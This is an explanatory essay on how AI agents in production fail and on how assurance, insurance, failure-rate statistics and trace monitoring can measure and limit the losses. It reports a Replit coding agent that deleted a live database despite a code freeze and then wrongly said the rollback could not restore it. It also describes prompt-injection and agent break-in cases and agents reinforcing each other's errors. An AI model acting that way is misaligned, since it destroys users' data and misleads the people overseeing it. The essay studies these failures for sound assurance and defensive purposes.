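# Assurance, insurance and coded guardrails for AI agents in production

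## AI agents in production, how they fail and who bears the loss

An AI agent is software that runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. The agent plans a task and carries it out through other software, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies now let agents answer customers, issue refunds, write code and change databases. Engineers say an agent is in production when customers or staff are using it for real work, rather than testing it before release. Mistakes in production cost money, and two trades, assurance and insurance, have developed in response. Assurance supplies evidence that a system meets stated requirements, with someone other than the builder producing or checking the evidence. Insurance transfers the cost of a failure to a company that charges a premium and has set money aside to cover it.

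Much of the published work on insuring agents comes from parties with something to sell. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes at length how such insurance could work, and Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC certifies and insures AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*), and it wrote a standard for them, AIUC-1. The company gains when businesses conclude that they need a certificate and a policy, so its claims on that point deserve skepticism. The paper's co-authors include insurers, academics and staff of AI companies, who do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

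### What an agent is made of and who stands around it

An agent that handles refunds for an online shop, for example, is built around a model that reads the customer's message and produces the next step. The developer's instructions, given to the model as text before each conversation, describe its job. Tools are the functions the model can call, such as looking up an order or sending money back. Permissions limit what the tools can do, such as whether they can refund any amount or only up to $50, and whether they can change the order database or only read it. The agent also uses data, here the order history and refund policy, and needs a rule for when to hand the conversation to a human. Each task leaves a trace, which is the ordered record of messages, tool calls and results.

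An agent's risk comes from the whole deployed system. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow. Knowing which model an agent runs on is therefore little help in estimating the losses it could cause.

Several companies usually share responsibility for one agent. The model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, owns the language model and sells access to it. The agent developer adds the instructions and tools. Trout and colleagues give the examples of Cursor, which makes a coding agent, and Harvey, which serves lawyers. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent, perhaps a bank or a hospital group, and the customer is whoever deals with the agent. One firm can hold some or all of these roles.

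An auditor examines the agent or the company behind it against a written standard. An insurer promises to pay for certain losses, and a reinsurer insures the insurer against having to pay for too many at once. A managing general agent, which is a company and not software, may operate between the insurer and the policyholder. It designs, prices and issues policies on the insurer's behalf, while the insurer funds the claims.

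### Four kinds of failure

Trout and colleagues sort failures into four kinds. The most familiar is unreliability, where an agent handles one task correctly but fails at a similar one, or makes a fluent but false statement. Their example is an Air Canada chatbot that described a refund the airline did not offer.

An agent can also act against the intent of its user or developer, because the model misread the request or pursued some other objective. For example, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database after its user had told it to stop making any changes.

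Security weaknesses are different because somebody else exploits them. An attacker may hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read (prompt injection), or find a tool to which the developer gave far too much access. Trout and colleagues cite a case in which an autonomous agent broke into Lilli, an internal AI platform with more than 40,000 users at the consultancy McKinsey. Within two hours, the agent could read and change the database, including the instructions governing Lilli. An intruder could therefore have altered the advice given to thousands of consultants without changing the model.

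Finally, agents that each work tolerably well alone can fail in combination. They may duplicate or undo one another's work, collude, or set off a cascade of errors. Trout and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment rather than an actual loss. Two agents met the same scam, and each correctly classified it as fake but then took the other's agreement as confirmation instead of checking independently. No harm resulted, but the same exchange could have reinforced a wrong answer just as firmly.

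The boundaries are loose, and the two best-known cases fit their labels less well than the summary suggests.

### The Air Canada chatbot

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that contradicted this and ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions, applied for the reduction on 17 November, and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline offered a $200 coupon but no refund.

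British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case. The tribunal treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the airline owed the customer a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The duty arose from the ordinary relationship between a business and a consumer. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule by following the link. The tribunal answered that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website over another, or check one against the other.

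Air Canada also argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". Many retellings wrongly attribute the "separate legal entity" wording to the airline. He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website and that the company was responsible for everything on the website. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees.

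The Air Canada chatbot case is weak evidence about how language models fail, because nobody established what kind of software the chatbot was. Air Canada supplied no information about it, and the law firm McMillan observed in *A Word of Caution* that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a scripted bot with an outdated answer would fit the facts just as well. Trout and colleagues write that the chatbot hallucinated the policy, which has not been established, and that courts ordered the airline to honour the discount, when in fact a tribunal awarded damages.

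*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is stronger as evidence about who pays, since the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on the technology. Sookman (2024) reads the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on liability for tools that follow a fixed program. But it is a single small-claims ruling, decided on written submissions. The airline had an employee argue its case and never produced the contract terms it relied on, so a better-prepared defendant might do better.

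### The Replit deletion

Replit sells an AI agent that writes, tests and launches an application from the user's plain-language description. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, used it to build an app in July 2025. He was delighted at first, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes him calling it the most addictive app he had ever used. By then he had run up $607.70 in charges in three and a half days, on top of a $25 monthly plan.

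Gil reports in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that by day four the agent was overwriting parts of the app unprompted and filling the database with fictional people. Lemkin imposed a freeze on changes. On day eight, after a database query came back empty, the agent issued commands that destroyed the live data, which by SaaStr's own count comprised 1,206 executive records and nearly 1,200 company profiles. Lemkin had repeated his instructions many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters.

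The agent then wrote that Replit's rollback function could not restore the database and that every earlier version was gone. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. He described the false messages as lying, but SaaStr also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which would explain the error without any intent to deceive. The agent's apology, which used the word "panicked" and was widely quoted (Fortune, 2025), is also poor evidence of why it acted. A language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

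The chronology does not support Trout and colleagues' statement that the agent faked about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion. Gil dates the first invented entries to several days before the deletion, and The Register lists the 4,000 fictional people as a separate error.

The loss was possible because Replit had designed its service to use a single database for both development and live use, which Lemkin had not realised. The model received his eleven warnings as text alongside its other input, and nothing outside the model enforced them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund. He also announced that Replit would separate the two databases automatically, improve rollback and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Replit's current documentation, *Production databases*, describes an agent that reads live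 data only through a read-only copy, a control that works whatever text the model produces. Lemkin also complained that no user could truly enforce a code freeze. That was harder to fix, and he doubted that the planning mode would do it.

His experience also casts doubt on an assumption in the fourfold scheme. Trout and colleagues leave out plain incapacity because, they argue, companies do not deploy agents that cannot do the job. Lemkin had already loaded a database with real records when he learned that Replit could not guarantee to run a routine code test without deleting the database.

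### Where the loss lands

Air Canada had to compensate a customer for what its chatbot told him. Contracts mostly prevent a deployer in that position today from recovering the money from the company whose model produced the statement.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, in the version current in November 2026, are a representative example. The customer takes the model "as is". Neither side owes the other consequential damages, meaning losses that follow from a failure, and the clause expressly includes lost profits, lost business and lost data. Any remaining liability is capped at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. If a deployer spent $40,000 on model access last year and its agent destroys records that cost $2 million to rebuild, the exclusion for lost data probably bars the claim entirely. If it did not, the cap would still limit recovery to $40,000, or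 2% of the loss.

Anthropic promises to defend its paying customers against lawsuits and cover the resulting judgments, but only when a third party alleges a breach of intellectual property. The promise does not cover a claim like Moffatt's. The terms also make the deployer responsible for deciding whether outputs suit its purpose and whether a human should review them, and require it to warn its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. In the Air Canada ruling, however, the customer had no obligation to double-check. The airline never put a prominent warning in evidence, so it is an open question whether one would have protected it from liability.

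OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which a new agreement replaced in January 2026, had the same twelve-month cap and excluded consequential damages, with exceptions including gross negligence and wilful misconduct. The new agreement still excludes consequential damages, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. ConductAtlas also reports that users of Dots, the personal agents OpenAI launched in September 2026, must set appropriate limits, monitor the agents and bear liability for the agents' transactions.

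All this is defensible because a provider sells one model into thousands of uses it cannot see, often for small fees, and the deployer decided to connect it to a payments system. But the deployer cannot inspect or repair the model. Both points are true, which is why the developer between provider and deployer matters. Rosanes describes a likely dispute in which the business blames the developer's system, and the developer replies that the business configured it badly or gave it too much access. Either argument could have succeeded in Lemkin's case.

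These clauses bind only the parties that agreed to them, so an outsider who is harmed can still sue the provider directly. The solar installer Wolf River Electric, for example, sued Google for at least $110 million over false statements in AI-generated search summaries. Such suits are growing in size, but they don't help a deployer that has lost its own records.

Firms have responded by retaining human sign-off, and Xu and colleagues argue that they do so to keep someone accountable when an agent makes a costly mistake. Sign-off is sensible for dangerous actions but expensive as a default, because agents were supposed to save money by working without a human. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed adoption because they feared errors.

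### Five ways of gaining confidence

A deployer that wants to remove some of those humans needs another reason to trust the agent. Monitoring, which means collecting traces from live work and checking them for failures, might have flagged the invented people in Lemkin's database four days before the deletion. But it covers only what the agent has already done, and a month without detected failures is weak evidence about a failure that occurs once in a hundred thousand tasks.

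Guardrails are checks outside the model that allow, block, change or escalate an input, output or action. A well-made guardrail can rule out a specific event, such as a delete command reaching a live database, if every route to the database passes through it. It does not protect against mistakes that nobody wrote a rule for. A rule about database commands, for example, would not have helped Moffatt.

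Standards list the precautions a careful company should take, such as keeping test and live databases separate. A company that meets a standard has taken the precautions its drafters knew about, but compliance doesn't measure how often the company's agent still fails.

In an audit, an outsider checks whether the company does what the standard requires. The finding is stronger evidence than the company's own word, but it describes the system at the time of the audit, and a new model or tool can make it out of date the following week.

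Insurance is a contract to pay for specified losses. An insurer that examines an agent and sets a price for covering it risks its own money on its judgement, which auditors seldom do. Trout and colleagues base much of their case for insurance on this difference. But an insured agent is not necessarily safe, because an insurer can profit from covering a bad agent if the premium is high enough. The deployer also bears any losses the policy excludes.

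## How much use it takes to establish a failure rate

A company deciding whether its refund agent can work without human sign-off wants to know how often the agent will fail on next month's customers. Usually it has only a test score, perhaps 90% on a few hundred tasks written by the developer. The failure rate in production can be much lower or higher than in the test, and the direct way to measure it is to check many real tasks. The number needed depends on how rare the failures are and how much the agent changes while the tasks are being checked.

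### Why a test score is not a failure rate

Test tasks are rarely a random sample of the work. Suppose half of an airline agent's test questions concern bereavement fares and half concern lost bags, and the agent fails on 10% of the fare questions and 1% of the bag questions. Its failure rate on the test is 5.5%. If customers ask about lost bags fifty times as often as about bereavement fares, its failure rate in production is about 1.2%. A developer that knows the real mix can correct for this, but only for the kinds of question it tested.

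Engineers in older fields define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why this definition does not yet apply to agents. The definition requires an agreed meaning of failure, but it is unclear whether an agent has failed if it reaches the right result by skipping an identity check. It also requires a known distribution of demands, but an agent may meet any web page, tool or wording. Finally, it requires fixed conditions, but the data, software and users around an agent keep changing.

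Some test scores are wrong because the test itself contains errors. τ-bench is a widely used test in which agents serve simulated customers, changing bookings and issuing refunds. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. The measured accuracy of the agents they tested rose markedly, although the agents had not improved.

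### Succeeding every time

An average success rate also doesn't show how an agent's failures are spread across tasks. For example, two agents could both succeed 90% of the time. Agent A has a 90% chance on every task, while agent B always succeeds on half its tasks and has an 80% chance on the other half. If each agent tries the same task eight times, the chance that all eight tries succeed is 0.9^8, or 43%, for A. For B it averages 58%, because the chance is 100% on half the tasks and 0.8^8, or 17%, on the other half.

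Researchers write this measure as pass^k, the chance that all k tries at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. For a given average success rate, pass^k is lowest when every task is equally likely to fail, as with Agent A. At the other extreme, Agent C always succeeds on 90% of its tasks and always fails on the rest, so its pass^k is 90% for any k. C is the easiest of the three to manage, because the deployer can find the tasks that fail and send them to a human.

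A more common figure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. Agent A's pass@8 is 99.999999%. That figure is useful to a programmer who can throw away seven bad drafts, but less useful for a refund agent, which moves money on every try.

### What repeated tests found

*Humanity's First Exam*, a 2026 paper by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, measured the consistency of eighteen models on 544 short questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that have changed names, reordered clauses or an altered layout. Each model answered every question six times without tools.

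Kelly and colleagues used the six runs to calculate pass^4, the chance that four runs picked at random would all be correct. If a model got five of the six right, its single-try score on that question is 83%, but its pass^4 is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four exclude the failed run. The strictest measure requires four correct runs on each of the four questions in a family, sixteen in total.

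The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and scored 92.4% on the sixteen-run measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%. The gap between them grew from 6.6 percentage points on one try to 29.4 when every try had to succeed. The weakest model, Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell from 68.7% to 18.6%. Much of this drop occurs because a model has sixteen chances to fail. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half from questions it got right only some of the time. Testing each question once will expose a consistent failure but can easily miss an intermittent one.

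None of these percentages is a failure rate in use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which a refund agent may seldom see. The results also don't show that models are less consistent than people. The volunteers who checked the original questions got 90.8% of them right, which is below the best models' single-try scores, but nobody tested whether the volunteers could get sixteen in a row right.

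Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents that use tools. They ran each model five times on the 26 remaining airline tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test that involves web browsing and handling files. One of their twelve measures is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs on a task that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on a task gets 1 for it, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. Agents A, B and C would score 0.64, 0.68 and 1.

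Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, while overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail, but several did noticeably worse when the request was reworded. The agents also rated their own confidence after each task. On the airline tasks, most of these ratings were no better than chance at separating successes from failures, so a deployer could not rely on them to decide which cases to send to a human.

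The consistency measure somewhat overstates how consistent erratic agents are. With only five runs, a task that an agent truly gets right half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, predate most of those Kelly and colleagues tested, so the trend may have changed since. But both studies found that agents and models with high average scores still failed on tasks they could do.

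### What a clean record proves

Suppose a deployer draws n real tasks at random, checks each one and finds no failures. If the agent fails on each task with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p that would have made the record less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that survives:

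p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent completes n tasks without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 5,000 such tasks, the agent may still be failing on as many as 6 in 10,000. At a million conversations a month, that would be 600 failures.

| Clean random tasks | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a month at one million conversations |
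|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 6 in 10,000 | 600 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound. One failure in n tasks raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a deployer that wants to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 would then need about 47,000 tasks instead of 30,000. Laboratory tests use far fewer tasks. An agent that got all 26 of the airline tasks right could still fail on about one in nine tasks of the same kind.

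The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. A developer can reach 5,000 trials by running 50 scenarios a hundred times each, but if the outcome depends mostly on the scenario, the evidence is worth little more than 50 trials, and the ceiling is about 6% rather than 0.06%. Variants of a scenario can help. Kelly and colleagues found that a model that failed one question was only slightly more likely than usual to fail others in the same family, so a reworded question provided nearly as much evidence as a new one. The formula also assumes that every failure is noticed. If reviewers catch only half of all failures, the ceiling doubles.

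Adversarial simulations break the assumption of random sampling, so they don't give a failure rate for ordinary customers. If a red team runs 5,000 attacks on an agent and none succeeds, a company can conclude at most that fewer than 6 in 10,000 attacks of that sort would succeed. Attacks are harder than normal work, but a clean result is a conservative estimate for normal work only if the attacks cover everything that goes wrong there. Jake Moffatt got a wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot by asking an ordinary question about bereavement fares. Likewise, 200 successful attacks out of 5,000 do not mean that 4% of customers will have trouble. Companies should use red teaming to find out how badly an agent can fail.

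### Failures too rare to observe

Some failures are so serious that even 1 in 10,000 is far too many. For aviation, Rabanser and colleagues cite a US Federal Aviation Administration target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate through observation alone would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

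Littlewood and Strigini (1993) set out the problem for software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They use Bayesian statistics, starting with a degree of belief in each possible failure rate and revising it as evidence comes in. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start, then after n tasks without a failure, the chance that the next m also have none is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). This is about one half when m equals n, so an agent that has handled a million conversations without a failure has only about an even chance of handling the next million without one.

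Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the frequency calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Showing that the fleet was modestly better than human drivers would take billions of miles.

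Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) replied in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that such calculations leave out everything engineers knew before the test began. This knowledge can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose engineers are 90% sure, before any trial, that an agent fails at most once in 100,000 tasks, and the deployer wants to be 95% sure that it fails less than once in 10,000. The least favourable case consistent with that belief is that the rate is either exactly 1 in 100,000 or just above 1 in 10,000. The odds on the lower rate start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1. Each task completed without a failure multiplies those odds by about 1.00009, so about 8,300 tasks without a failure are enough.

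If the engineers had been only 50% sure, the same calculation would give about 33,000 tasks, so their opinion would not have reduced the testing, while at 95% the deployer would have needed no trial. Prior evidence therefore reduces the testing only when it is already strong, and somebody has to justify it. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify it at the levels aviation demands. An engineer can read the code of a guardrail that blocks delete commands on every route to a database and make a good case for it, but it is hard to see what would justify similar confidence in a language model's answer to a question nobody has asked before.

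### What earlier experience is worth after an update

All these calculations assume that the agent stays the same while its record builds up, but agents rarely do. Deployers edit instructions and add tools, and providers replace models. Kelly and colleagues, for example, used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select their questions, but by the time of their main evaluation Google had withdrawn it and was redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

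Changing a setting can matter as much as changing a model. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the amount of reasoning GPT-6.2 Astra did before answering, its score on the sixteen-run measure fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. Gemini 4 Neon's score stayed about level under the same kind of change. A deployer that lowered the setting to save money could not have predicted which result it would get.

One way to carry old experience forward is to count each earlier task as some fraction w of a new one. After 30,000 clean tasks with the old version and 1,000 with the new, the ceiling on the failure rate becomes 3/(1,000 + 30,000w). That is about 1 in 10,000 if the old record counts in full, about 2 in 10,000 if it counts for half, and 30 in 10,000 if it counts for nothing. Actuaries make a similar judgement, which they call credibility, when they decide how much weight to give one customer's claims history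 against that of a wider group. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies the idea to driverless cars that move into new operating conditions.

A deployer cannot determine the right value of w from the clean tasks alone. It can look at how much earlier updates changed the failure rate, if it measured those changes. It can also replay stored conversations through both versions and compare the results. This works well for single answers but less well for long tasks, because the new version may ask the customer something the old one never asked, and the stored conversation has no reply to it.

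### The record of driverless cars

Driverless taxis provide the best example of a company showing reliability through use. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had little evidence at first. It acknowledged in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) that 6.1 million miles were too few to draw conclusions about severe crashes, and that zero or low counts gave only bounds on the true rate.

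Waymo then worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare its third-party liability claims, in which someone outside the car seeks payment for an injury or damaged property, with those against human drivers. These claims roughly measure the crashes for which a driver was responsible, and they are also what an insurer pays for. The first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles. It found no injury claims, and 0.78 property claims per million miles against 3.26 for human drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cautions that the human figure relied on estimated mileage and may be inaccurate.

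The study found no injury claims for Waymo's cars, a 100% reduction in the observed rate, but by the 3/n rule the true rate could have been as high as 0.79 per million miles, compared with roughly one for human drivers. The study was therefore just large enough to suggest that Waymo's cars have a lower rate of injury claims than human drivers, but much too small to estimate the difference.

Waymo (2024) announced a second study that December, covering 25.3 million miles in four cities. Human drivers would be expected to generate 78 property claims and 26 injury claims over that distance, based on more than 500,000 claims in Swiss Re's data. Waymo had nine and two, reductions of 88% and 92%. Two injury claims are consistent with an underlying average of up to 6.3, so the true reduction in injury claims was probably at least 76%, assuming that the human baseline is right. Waymo also reports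 that its cars did better than human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, so the difference isn't due only to older cars in the baseline that lack modern safety features.

By June 2026 Waymo's fleet had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also reports 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, or about three where human drivers would have had 58. The mileage is almost exactly what Kalra and Paddock called for, but their figure was for a record with no deaths, and Waymo's table combines deaths with serious injuries.

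Individual cities still have too little data to establish the rates of rare outcomes. In Atlanta, Waymo had statistically significant results for injuries and airbag deployments after 5.4 million miles. Its table now also shows no serious crashes there in 8.6 million miles, a 100% reduction. But human drivers would have had only about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have none about 15% of the time.

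Waymo has an interest in these numbers, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers, went through federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute put Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million miles. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The overall result varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

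The insurance trade association NAMIC wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before its members price automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). This is reasonable, because the eleven claims in the second Swiss Re study are good evidence of how often claims occur but too few to establish what an average claim costs.

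Waymo also changed its software repeatedly over those 271 million miles, so no single version has driven them all. Waymo uses a safety case, a structured argument backed by test evidence, to decide whether a new version is fit for the road. It then uses the crash record to check whether that process works. The record is therefore mainly evidence about how Waymo builds and approves its software, and it supports trust in the next version to the extent that the process stays the same.

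### Why agents have no such record

Trout and colleagues argue that agents change too fast for conventional actuarial models, because the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. They suggest that insurers use performance evaluation scores as "quasi-actuarial data" to set prices. AIUC, where Trout works, benefits if insurers rely on technical evaluation over claims history. Waymo's experience suggests that rapid change is only part of the difficulty. Its software also changed, but it still built up a useful record because it controlled the cars, the software and the approval of each release. A deployer whose provider replaces the underlying model has much less control.

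Agents also lack a common unit of use like the mile for cars, because an agent's "task" may be a one-line answer or a day of programming. Even among driverless-car companies, IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the others do not publish their mileage. American law requires these companies to report crashes to a federal regulator, but a shop whose agent refunds the wrong amount has no comparable duty. There is also no data on refund clerks' errors comparable to Swiss Re's 200 billion miles of human driving.

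Waymo needed years to accumulate its miles, but an agent that handles a million conversations a month gets through 30,000 in less than a day. A deployer could therefore measure its own rate of common failures quickly, provided it can tell which conversations failed. A car crash is usually obvious to everyone involved, but a customer who gets a plausible wrong answer may never find out. Reading 30,000 conversations to find the failures would take one person 1,000 hours at two minutes each.

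## Monitoring agents in production

A deployer that cannot afford to read every conversation can record them all, read a sample and use software to search the rest. It has to do this continuously so that it can act when failures become more common.

### What a trace records

A trace consists of spans, each recording one operation, such as a call to the model or to a tool. A span holds the operation's name, its start and end times, whether it returned an error, and any details the developer attached. It also holds identifiers for the trace and for the span that started it, so software can put the operations back in order even if they ran on different computers.

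Suppose a shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, and a customer asks for $80 back. The trace might contain these spans:

| Operation | Started | Took | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent run | 0.0 s | 9.2 s | Agent version, conversation number |
| Model call | 0.1 s | 2.4 s | Model decides to look up the order |
| Tool: look up order | 2.6 s | 0.4 s | Delivered 41 days ago |
| Model call | 3.1 s | 2.9 s | Model decides to refund |
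| Tool: issue refund | 6.1 s | 0.8 s | $80, successful |
| Model call | 7.0 s | 2.1 s | Model writes a polite confirmation |

Every operation succeeded, so a conventional monitoring system that looks for errors and slow responses would miss that the agent should have refused the refund. To catch the mistake, a person or program has to compare the trace with the shop's policy.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording this kind of data, publishes conventions that set standard names for AI agent runs, model calls and tool calls, and for details such as which model the developer requested and which one produced the response. This lets a deployer switch monitoring software without rewriting its agent. By default, the conventions leave out message text and tool inputs and results because they may contain personal data, though developers can choose to record them. Under that default,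 the shop's trace would show that the agent looked up an order and issued a refund, but not the delivery date that made the refund wrong.

The record also has to identify the version of every component that produced it, so that people can tell whether a rise in failures began with an update. Anil Venugopal, technology chief at a software vendor, advises insurers in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How to Move Insurance AI From Pilot to Production* to tie each agent to a documented model version and to control changes to its instructions as strictly as changes to the model. Venugopal also recommends storing every decision with its inputs, the agent version, the model settings and any human override.

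### Choosing which traces to read

A random sample of traces gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, and the 3/n bound applies to it. But it is a poor way to find rare, expensive mistakes. Suppose the shop's agent handles 100,000 conversations a month, 2,000 of which involve refunds above $200, and reviewers can read 1,000. A random sample would include only about 20 of the large refunds.

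The reviewers could instead read 500 large refunds and 500 other conversations. Suppose they find 25 failures among the large refunds and five among the rest. They have found failures in 3% of the traces they read, but the agent's overall failure rate is much lower, because they deliberately read too many large refunds. Each large refund they read stands for four (2,000 divided by 500), and each other conversation stands for 196 (98,000 divided by 500):

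25 × 4 + 5 × 196 = 1,080 failures in 100,000 conversations, or about 1.1%

This correction works only if every conversation had some chance of being selected and the deployer knows that chance. A team that reads only complaints can't calculate a failure rate, however many it reads. The estimate is also less precise than it looks, because just five failures among the ordinary conversations account for 980 of the 1,080 estimated failures, and finding one more would have added 196.

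Some companies already combine automated scoring with expert review. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) describes teams that have a model score its confidence in each of the agent's responses. Experts check the responses with low scores, plus a random share of those with high scores. Without the random share, they would miss errors in responses the model had scored highly.

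### Grading with an imperfect grader

Coded rules are the cheapest way to grade an agent's work. A few lines of code can compare every refund with the delivery date, but simple rules can't determine whether an answer about bereavement fares was misleading. People can judge that, but they are slow. A second language model can assess every trace in this way, but it will miss some failures and flag some good work.

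To measure those errors, reviewers grade a set of traces by hand and run the model grader on the same set. They count the share of failures it catches, s, and the share of good traces it wrongly flags, f. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the grader will flag a share q of all traces, where q = s·p + f·(1 − p). Rearranging gives the true rate:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

The formula epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test can also estimate an agent's failure rate from an imperfect grader. Suppose a grader catches 80% of failures, flags 2% of good traces, and flags 3% of traces overall. The true failure rate is then (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.3%. In 10,000 traces, there would be about 128 failures, of which the grader would catch 103 and miss 25. It would also flag 197 good traces, so about two-thirds of its flags would be false.

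The result is very sensitive to f. If reviewers measured f on 500 good traces and the grader flagged ten, the real false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 3.6%. At 1%, the estimated failure rate would be 2.5%. At 3% or more, false alarms alone would account for every flag, and the agent might not be failing at all.

A deployer can avoid relying on old measurements of the grader by checking its work each month. In the example, reviewers could read all 300 flagged traces, confirm 103 failures, and read a random 500 of the 9,700 traces that the grader passed. If they find one failure in the 500, the best estimate is that the grader missed about 19 failures in total, though it could have missed as many as 92. The failure rate is then about 1.2%, and probably no higher than 2%.

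Hand-checking is especially important when the grader runs on the same model as the agent. If the agent misreads the shop's policy on opened goods, a grader that misreads it the same way will approve the refund. Asking the same model again may not help, because Kelly and colleagues' repeated runs showed that models get some questions wrong every time. The deployer can use a different provider's model as grader, or give the grader information the agent lacked, such as the final state of the order database.

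Comparing two graders' findings also gives a rough estimate of how many failures both missed. Suppose a person and a model separately read the same traces. The person finds 40 failures, the model finds 50, and 25 are on both lists. The model caught 25 of the person's 40, or 62.5%. If it catches the same share of all failures, there were 80 in total, 15 more than the 65 the two found between them. But if the person and the model tend to miss the same failures, the true number is higher.

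### Setting a target and raising the alarm

The deployer has to decide how many failures it will tolerate. A limit of 1% on 100,000 conversations a month allows 1,000 failures, which software engineers call an error budget. If the agent has failed 600 times by the end of the first week, the team stops making other changes and looks for the cause. A single limit for all failures would be a mistake, since it would count a misspelt name and a refund to a stranger's bank account equally.

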